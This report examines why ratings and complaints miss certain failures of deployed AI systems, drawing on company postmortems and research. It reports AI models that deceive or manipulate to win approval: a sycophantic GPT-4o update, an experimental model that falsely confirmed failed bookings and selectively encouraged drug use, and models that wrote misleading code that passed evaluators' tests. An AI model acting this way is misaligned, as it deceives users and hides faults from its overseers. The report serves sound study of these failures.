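# Failures of deployed AI systems that user feedback is poorly placed to detect

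## How a failure in a deployed AI system reaches its developer

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use iterative deployment, which means they test a model, release it, watch how it fails in real use, and correct the next version by changing the model or the software around it. Much of what they learn comes from user feedback, which here means ratings, complaints, public posts and measured preferences between versions. Developers can also find failures that nobody complained about by searching records of conversations, but this report calls that log analysis and doesn't count it as user feedback.

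User feedback reveals many failures, but it is poorly placed to detect wrong answers that look right, harm to people who never used the system, slow changes in what users believe or can do unaided, and rare actions with severe consequences. Tracing a failure from when it happens to when somebody fixes it helps show why.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks) will arrive. In the discontinuous view, AI systems jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers then learn little from earlier systems about the one that matters, and can only rehearse for it by treating today's models with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it reasoned this way when it at first withheld GPT-2,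 an early language model, for fear of malicious use. In the continuous view, the first general system is one in a series of steadily more useful systems, each similar enough to the next that developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI writes that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

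OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the misuse the company encountered after it opened GPT-3 to outside developers. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had capped the length of generated text for that reason. It then encountered spam for dubious medical products and people roleplaying racist fantasies, and a pilot study found that the length cap did little to reduce violations. OpenAI probably would not have learned either of these things from research alone.

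OpenAI does not present iterative deployment as sufficient on its own. It warns that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and expects it may have to limit some future models to trusted users or controlled settings. In his April statement *Our principles*, OpenAI chief executive Altman (2026) ranks iterative deployment among the most important things the company has figured out, but also says it is not the only safety strategy. Critics have mostly challenged the premises behind the practice. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts it for present models but thinks that AI has already made several sudden jumps and will make more, and that a developer must also use deployment to learn when to stop. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's post but accused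 the company of rewriting its own history.

The argument also assumes that the people who could fix the current system's failures will find out about them. This premise has drawn less attention than continuity. If nobody notices a failure at any step, developers can't learn from it, however many small steps they take. OpenAI came close to making this point at the end of its 2022 post, where it asked which safety incidents it might still be failing to detect.

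### The detection chain

Correcting a failure in a deployed AI system involves several steps. Someone notices the failure, attributes it to the AI and reports it. The developer then recognises a pattern among the reports, attempts a fix and checks that it worked.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes the human half of this chain in its account of why so few injuries become legal disputes. It divides the path into "naming" (seeing that one has suffered an injury), "blaming" (holding someone responsible) and "claiming" (asking that party for a remedy). Its example is a shipyard worker who has installed asbestos insulation for ten years and takes it for granted that he will have trouble breathing. He won't take his condition to court unless he first sees it as an injury. According to the paper, most of the losses happen at these early stages,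 so anyone who studies only court cases gets a distorted picture of the harm. A developer who studies only complaints gets a similarly distorted picture of a system's failures.

**Noticing** depends on the user as well as on the failure. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those that went wrong. Their companion study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), sorted conversations by the user's skill with AI. It found that 59% of failures were visible in the conversation among the most fluent users, and 12% among the least fluent. Skilled users' troubles are therefore probably overrepresented in what reaches developers. These percentages measure noticing only roughly, because a user who spots a bad answer and closes the window leaves the same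 record as one who believes it.

**Attribution** is easy when a chatbot prints Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. This happened to some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in August 2025, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Attribution is much harder when a chatbot's plausible but wrong figure goes into a budget in March and the shortfall appears in October. By then, a manager may well blame the forecast, a colleague or the market.

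**Reporting** takes effort and usually brings the reporter nothing. Felstiner and colleagues observed that people often voice a grievance to those close to them but never to the party they hold responsible. A thumbs-down takes one click, but a report that an engineer can use has to include the request, the answer and what was wrong with it. Someone other than the user may have none of this information and no feedback button.

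Developers can be slow to recognise a pattern even when users report problems. On August 5, 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. Users complained early in the month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. By then two more bugs had appeared. A routine change on August 29 made the routing error worse, and in the worst hour 16% of that model's requests went to the wrong servers. Other users saw nothing wrong, and the reports contradicted each other. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

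Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes between March 4 and April 16 affected different users at different times, and together looked like a vague general decline. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code review missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers trying to reproduce it. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20, and credited the users who sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples online.

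**Acting** on feedback can cause another failure. Anthropic made the first of those three changes, lowering Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, after users complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users then found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change about five weeks later. In this case, the people harmed by the fix were also users, and they reported the problem.

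Checking a fix takes more than waiting for complaints to stop. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software on one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and its engineers added a patch to work around the problem. In August 2025 they corrected what they thought was the root cause and removed the patch, which had been hiding a deeper bug. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, raises the worry more generally, with the example of an executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard and gets software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training AI models on human approval has the same effect. Whether or not he is right in general, approval can mislead. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model did well with users in tests, but the company withdrew it within days because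 the model had become too flattering.

### The arithmetic

Each step loses some of the failures that survived the one before. The chance that a single occurrence gives the developer a usable signal is therefore a product:

P(signal) = P(noticed) × P(attributed, given noticed) × P(reported, given attributed) × P(recognised, given reported)

The conditions matter because the users who reach a given step are not typical of all users. A user careful enough to catch a false citation is probably also more likely than average to report it, so multiplying averages taken over all users would give the wrong answer. The formula leaves out acting and checking because they happen after the signal has arrived.

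In a hypothetical case, a failure occurs 10,000 times. Users notice 5,000 of the occurrences (50%), attribute 4,000 of those to the AI (80%) and report 200 of those (5%). The developer recognises about 100 of the reports (50%) as part of a pattern. Although 99% of the evidence has been lost, the developer still has plenty to work with, because a failure in a popular product occurs so many times.

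Epidemiologists routinely do this kind of calculation. For a case of food poisoning to enter the US laboratory statistics, the patient must see a doctor and give a specimen, the laboratory must test for the right organism and find it, and the result must reach the health authorities (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011, *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*). Among people with bloody diarrhoea, 35% sought care and 36% of those gave a specimen, so about 13% of these cases got past the first two steps. For milder cases the rates were 18% and 19%, which left about 3%. Researchers estimate the true total by multiplying the number of confirmed cases to account for those missed. One confirmed *Campylobacter* infection represents about 53 illnesses and one *Salmonella* infection about 39, but one invasive *Listeria* infection, which is usually severe, represents only 1.7 (Scallan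 Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*).

They can do this because a separate survey measures the losses from outside the chain by asking members of the public whether they have been ill and what they did about it. Such methods are much less settled for AI. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI systems and recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

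If the first factor is zero, the product is zero: 0 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0. Even ten million occurrences would then yield no signals. A bigger report button or more people to read the reports would raise only the other factors. Nor can the number of failures be estimated by scaling up the number of reports, because any multiple of zero is zero. Scallan and colleagues faced a similar problem with *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that no surveillance system routinely reported. They used blood samples from a national health survey, which can show infection in people who never went to a doctor about it.

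### Structural misses

A structural miss is a failure that more feedback of the same kind would not reveal, or would reveal only after serious harm. The Claude bugs were not structural misses, because users noticed and reported them, and the consequence was a delay of some weeks.

Random variation in the number of complaints can also hide a fault, but more feedback makes the fault easier to detect. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 unrelated complaints a week. If they arrive independently, the weekly count will typically vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000. A new fault that adds 20 complaints a week is hard to distinguish from that variation in a single week. After 25 weeks, the fault has added 500 complaints, while the chance variation in the other 25,000 is only about 158, so a developer who knows the usual rate can see that something is wrong. Real complaint rates drift, so detection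 may take longer.

Few steps block every signal, but enough signals must reach the developer before the damage is done. One usable report per million occurrences may be tolerable for a formatting error but hopeless for bad medical advice. Four classes of failure look likely to produce too few signals in time, and those signals are lost at different steps. In the table, "non-user" means a person affected by an AI system's output or action who was not using the system.

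| Class of failure | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|
| Errors that users do not notice | Noticing: the answer looks like a good one |
| Harms to non-users | Reporting: the person harmed has no channel to the developer, and the user may be content |
| Gradual effects on belief and dependence | Noticing and attribution: no single conversation looks wrong, and the change has many possible causes |
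| Rare actions with severe consequences | Occurrence: too few cases before the harm |

In 2022, OpenAI acknowledged the problem of harm to non-users, giving the example of fully automated copywriting, which can suit the people who publish the copy but degrade the information everyone else relies on. Wentworth compares gradual effects to those of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that only a large test lasting decades would have shown.

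Rare severe actions differ from other failures because every step after the failure may work perfectly. If an AI agent wipes a company's records once in ten million tasks, the company will notice, know what did it and complain, but the developer's first usable signal will come only after the records are gone. To get an earlier warning, the developer has to look for near misses that no customer would report. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this approach. OpenAI gave a model limited internal use under monitoring, found failures that its tests had missed, and paused access before any wider release. This was still iterative deployment, but it did not depend on customer complaints.

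## What user ratings and complaints record, and what training on them does

Developers use ratings, live tests, complaints and public posts to find faults and decide what to release. They also train models on some of this feedback, but a model trained to win approval may keep the faults its raters can't see.

### What each channel measures

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer record whether one person liked or disliked that answer. They don't record why, how much it mattered, or whether the answer was right. A thumbs-down for a dull poem counts the same as one for a dangerous dose of medicine, unless the user also fills in a form. Users usually click before they act on the answer, so the rating can't reflect what happened next.

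Very few users rate an AI system's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers had about 6,300 conversations with it and rated something in about 120 of them, or 2%. The rate was 0.6% when counted by individual turns. The paper attributes this to a lack of motivation to stop work and give an opinion. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models from users' replies, found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and its explanation is that happy users in particular tend to leave without commenting.

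A popular product can collect many ratings even if users rate few conversations, but the rated conversations are not a random sample. Hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. Google's programmers gave far more feedback in what they typed next than through the rating buttons, and an AI model classed about 7% of turns as negative in tone. Finding those turns requires log analysis, and Nam and colleagues warn that tone, like a rating, reflects the user's perception, and a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

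The design of the buttons loses further information. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that academic researchers ran with the online marketplace eBay. The researchers inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. They catalogued the feedback tools in the other 32, asked 24 eBay employees to assess some of them against usability criteria, and watched 13 eBay customers try a prototype.

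The customers readily chose the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. In more serious scenarios, such as a potentially harmful response, some looked instead for a report option or customer support, especially if they saw the thumbs as only a vote. Where products offered preset reasons for a bad rating, the list always covered output quality but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put those options where users were less likely to find them. Customers also doubted that they could tell whether something was a legal or privacy violation.

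Few of the products invited feedback on a whole conversation. This makes it hard to report a failure that builds up over many exchanges, because there may be no single answer to mark down. The reactions of thirteen eBay customers to imagined problems show that a person can notice a harm, want to report it, and still not press the feedback button that the developer tracks, though they can't show how many serious reports are missed this way.

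Live tests make up for the shortage of ratings. In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares its results with the current version's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at: thumbs, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Patterns of use include people who never rate anything. But these tests still measure what people like and whether they come back, and the developer usually sees an average.

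The average rating can rise even when a new version of a system harms a minority of users. Suppose 70% of ratings for the old version are positive. The new version raises this to 72% for 98% of users, but harms the other 2%, whose positive ratings fall to 30%. If everyone rates equally often, the overall figure is 0.98 × 72% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 71.2%, so the new version still beats the old one in a test that compares overall ratings.

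Written complaints and public posts can contain much more information than ratings, as the reproducible examples from Claude Code users did. But they take more effort to write, and a public post also needs an audience.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings and complaints disagreeing is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

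User ratings were part of the cause. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, which had some justification because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, said more bluntly that the company had given too much weight to the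 exchanges users liked.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. According to four employees, the winning candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Only the expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, had doubts.

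The two accounts differ on how clear those doubts were. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the New York Times reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, a few people's impressions conflicted with good numbers, and the company had no release test for sycophancy that might have settled the matter. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

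OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained straight away. One had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

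This episode supports the case for learning from deployment, since the public found in a weekend a fault that prepared tests and the A/B test had missed. OpenAI likewise says that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone. But user feedback had also helped to create the fault and then to get it approved. Feedback could play both roles because ratings and public posts measure different things. Someone who rates a flattering answer is judging one reply to their own question and may well think the praise deserved, while someone scrolling through other people's screenshots sees the same praise given to an idea for a soggy cereal cafe.

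Examples of the fault were also unusually easy to share. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that it seemed to affect every kind of user, so many people could post examples, and that these were often funny or infuriating. Many serious flaws affect only a small group of users and produce nothing that would make a popular post. If a medical chatbot mishandles one uncommon drug combination, the few people who discover it have nothing that would entertain a stranger. The speed of the April correction is therefore weak evidence about how fast OpenAI would hear of a fault like that.

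Even this fault was only partly corrected. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but no further, because an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The public had objected to the most absurd flattery, but a milder form remained in GG, which again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

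An earlier sign had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who were having wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. They felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders weren't complaining, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not tell how common such exchanges were.

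In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if the company measured something other than whether users return, because a higher return rate had counted in HH's favour. In the fuller post-mortem, OpenAI more usefully promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B results looked good.

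Later feedback pushed in the opposite direction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

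### How training on approval can hide what remains

The GPT-4o fault was visible once enough people looked, but training on approval may also produce faults that become less visible as training goes on. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of an executive who pays for fewer error messages. Deleting a message is often easier than fixing the bug behind it. Customers notice no difference at first, but the software gets worse over time because nobody repairs bugs that no longer produce error messages.

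People systematically overlook some kinds of mistake. If a model's answers vary at random, training on approval will favour answers with those kinds of mistake, even if nobody intends it to. Wentworth stresses that the model doesn't need to be very intelligent for this to happen. He grants that some problems do get fixed in the short run.

A little arithmetic shows why the developer can't easily tell the two apart. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *a* the chance that a rater approves a correct answer, and *f* the chance that a rater approves a wrong one. Then

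approval rate = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers correct or by leading raters to approve more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 65 answers in total. If the model improves until 70 answers are correct, raters approve 75. If the model instead gets no better at the task but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, raters also approve 75. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the number of wrong answers approved falls from 20 to 12 in the first and rises from 20 to 30 in the second.

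Wentworth considers the objection that companies create such incentives all the time and the world has survived. He replies that hidden problems do surface in disasters, and that twentieth-century technology limited how bad those disasters could be. His reply concerns catastrophe, but for ordinary products, how much of a rise in approval comes from *c* and how much from *f* is an empirical question.

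### An experiment with paid evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the usual form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people judge a model's answers, a preference model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the original model towards answers that the preference model scores highly.

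Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a puzzle. They hired 35 people to judge the first task, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the second, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after the training.

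For the question task, the researchers tried two preference models: a general one trained on data from a public website where people compare chatbots, and one specific to the task. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval and the share of wrong answers that people accepted both rose.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
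|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result shows the mechanism most clearly. A pilot study had found that evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the official set. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read and led evaluators to rely on those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the missed errors.

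*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but half of its evidence now looks doubtful. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that, in the question task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference models never saw the passages. Without the necessary text, a model can't learn to answer correctly and a preference model can't reward it for doing so, which means training can only make its answers more persuasive. When the critics reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

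When they restored the passages and switched to a newer model that could fit them, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the effect disappeared. They tested only the general preference model and did not repeat the human evaluations. The code had also cut off about a third of the problems in the programming task, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the result there.

The original researchers stood by their claim in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the preference model because real people don't have time to check long documents. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned this.

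The critics have the stronger argument about the paper's headline claim, because the experiment does not show that well-run training on paid evaluators' judgments makes models misleading. But the reply makes a point that matters for user feedback, since someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract they haven't read is in much the same position as the preference model that never saw the passage. The closest experiment would give the model the whole document and the rater none of it, and neither team isolated that case. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products through user feedback.

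### Experiments with simulated users

Carroll had already co-led an experiment on that. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-style ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers then trained it to favour the kinds of conversation that had earned especially good ratings over those that had earned especially bad ones. This resembles a developer repeatedly retraining a product on its customers' clicks.

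In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model gave sensible advice at first but learned to encourage them.

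Most real people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when the share was only 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage only them, while still treating the other 98% properly. A developer reading conversations at random would have to open about 50 to find one with such a user, and that conversation would have a good rating. This is worse than the A/B example above, where the minority's ratings at least went down.

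Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change in the trained models, and no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were of this kind. The remedies tested were also disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Travellers would discover a false confirmation by the time they reached the airport, but those talked out of a trip would have no apparent failure to report.

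The experiment used simulated users designed to be exploitable, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic, so it provides little evidence of how often real products behave this way. It does show that a fairly crude training method can produce such strategies when a few users reward them. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

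In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) extended the approach from users to audiences by training two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would appeal to simulated customers, voters and readers. In nine of ten cases, false or otherwise harmful content increased despite instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rates were low, which makes the relative increases look large. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while in the other model's posts it fell.

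In one check with real people, participants compared product descriptions from one of the models before and after training. They chose the trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons, even though misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%. Buyers are not the ones using the AI here, but a seller would optimise for their preferences.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

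Evidence from live products is scarcer, which makes an experiment by Han and colleagues at Meta valuable. They trained a model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts correlated at 0.95. They then used the predictor as a reward in training, alongside two others that scored helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting version on at least a million prompts from real users.

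| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The results in the last column arose because people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. Messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to have received one, so the model learned to say goodbye. At the higher weight it sometimes did so repeatedly, to users who had typed gibberish and shown no sign of leaving. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

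Because the starting rate was so low, the 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. A team that tracked only hearts would have released the model, even though it scored markedly worse on a measure built from expert judgments of helpfulness.

The researchers easily spotted the farewells by reading the output. Their predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely give a heart to an answer that turns them down. Training on such a signal puts little pressure on a model to be accurate, and a false statement in a warm tone is harder to notice than a misplaced goodbye.

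### How much weight ratings carry

No developer is known to train a major chatbot on user ratings alone. In 2025 OpenAI said its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It did not give the weights. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness at least twice the weight of hearts, and recommend that hearts influence a release only alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. Wentworth's executive has no information except his dashboard, so his case overstates the danger for a developer with good independent measures.

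Those measures can be very good for tasks where a computer can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. There is no such check for advice about a marriage or a career, and a preference model trained on experts' judgments will miss whatever the experts overlook.

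A developer also has to think of measuring a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. But the company had no release test for it, so its only evidence against the users' approval was a few testers' feeling that something was off.

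## Errors that users do not notice

A chatbot's false sentences are usually as well written as its true ones. A user who can't tell them apart by reading has to check, and many people have good reasons not to.

### Why errors pass unnoticed

People use chatbots largely to save time, and checking the answers takes up some of the time saved. Suppose checking an answer takes ten minutes, and acting on a wrong one wastes two hours. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about one answer in twelve is wrong. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, a sensible user checks everything and catches all 200 errors in 1,000 answers. If a newer model is wrong 5% of the time, the same user sensibly stops checking and misses all 50 errors. The user is better off with the newer model, but the developer, who could have received 200 complaints about the older one, can receive none about the newer one until the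 consequences appear.

That calculation includes only the user's own loss. An employee whose mistake will cost a client money has even less reason to spend the ten minutes, unless somebody at work is watching. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 study in which service workers' main reason for not validating AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. The article also points out that chatbots' design encourages people to assume that a polished answer is correct. Knowing about the problem offers little protection. A journalist who covers AI lost his job this year for publishing quotes that an AI had invented.

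Lack of expertise makes errors even harder to notice, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. A tenant who has to ask about the notice period in a tenancy agreement probably won't recognise a wrong answer, and may learn of the error months later from the landlord's lawyer. Programming is a partial exception, because faulty code often fails when it runs. Training on users' approval can make the problem worse by rewarding errors that convince people.

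### What 100,000 conversations contained

The largest attempt to count such errors is Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT conversations. They drew a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. Before sampling, they removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit material. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

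AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user. Then Claude Opus 4.6 read a summary of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether something had gone wrong. It labelled a failure "visible" if the user reacted, for example by complaining, correcting the AI or repeating the request. It labelled a failure "invisible" if the answer was wrong, off target or inadequate and the user did not react. It labelled conversations with both kinds of failure "mixed".

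By this measure, 62,557 conversations, or 63%, contained a failure. The failures were invisible in 79% of these conversations, visible in 12% and mixed in 9%. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system based on overt signs of trouble would catch just 12% of failures. That estimate is a little low, because a mixed conversation also contains a complaint. Such a system would flag 21% of the failed conversations, although in some it would find only part of what went wrong.

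The researchers also sorted the failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. A conversation can show more than one. The table gives an invented example of each of the seven main patterns.

| Archetype | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and does not say so | Someone asks how to clear a printer fault, gets steps for a different printer and never replies |
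| The silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different question | Someone wants a cover letter shortened and gets a new one |
| The confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | Someone asks where a quotation comes from and gets the title and page number of a book that does not exist |
| The drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal | A plan for low-salt meals turns into general recipes |
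| The death spiral | The AI repeats itself despite corrections | Someone asks three times for code without a certain library and gets the library each time |
| The contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier claim without acknowledging it | A traveller reads that no visa is necessary, then finds one on the packing list |
| The partial recovery | The AI repairs some of the failure | A corrected spreadsheet has the right total but keeps the faulty formula |

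The most common archetypes were the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap, each of which was more frequent than all visible failures combined. The eighth, for failures that fitted none of the others, applied to only ten conversations. Some archetypes involve a user who objects, because the researchers also applied the archetypes to mixed conversations.

Because the models were old, the researchers took 2,000 single questions from the data and had four newer models answer them, two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1). The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, and the same three archetypes were the most common. In Sonnet's answers, the conspicuous faults almost disappeared. Off-topic drift, for example, fell from 74 cases to none. Answering without first asking a necessary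 question fell less, from 39.5% of answers to 21.7%.

### How much of the finding holds up

The 79% figure depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the transcripts the user sent only one message, so those transcripts could not contain an objection to the answer. Almost any failed conversation of this kind counts as a walkaway, which is defined as an answer that falls short followed by no further message from the user. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the invisible share fell to 50%.

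The rerun paired old questions with new answers, and no user was there to react, so the remaining failures were bound to be invisible. The rerun therefore can't test visibility, but it does provide evidence about how often newer models fail and in what ways.

The overall failure rate of 63% is also uncertain. "Inadequate" is a broad category, and a user may be happy with an answer that a strict grader would mark down. If single-message conversations failed 41.7% of the time, as in the rerun's baseline, about 98% of the longer conversations must have failed to bring the total to 63%. That seems unlikely, so the two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing.

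The AI labels may also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the judgments about failure when both read the same summary of tags, but on only 86% when they read the conversations themselves. On whether a conversation contained a factual error, their agreement scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All of these figures compare one model with another, so they don't reveal mistakes that both models make.

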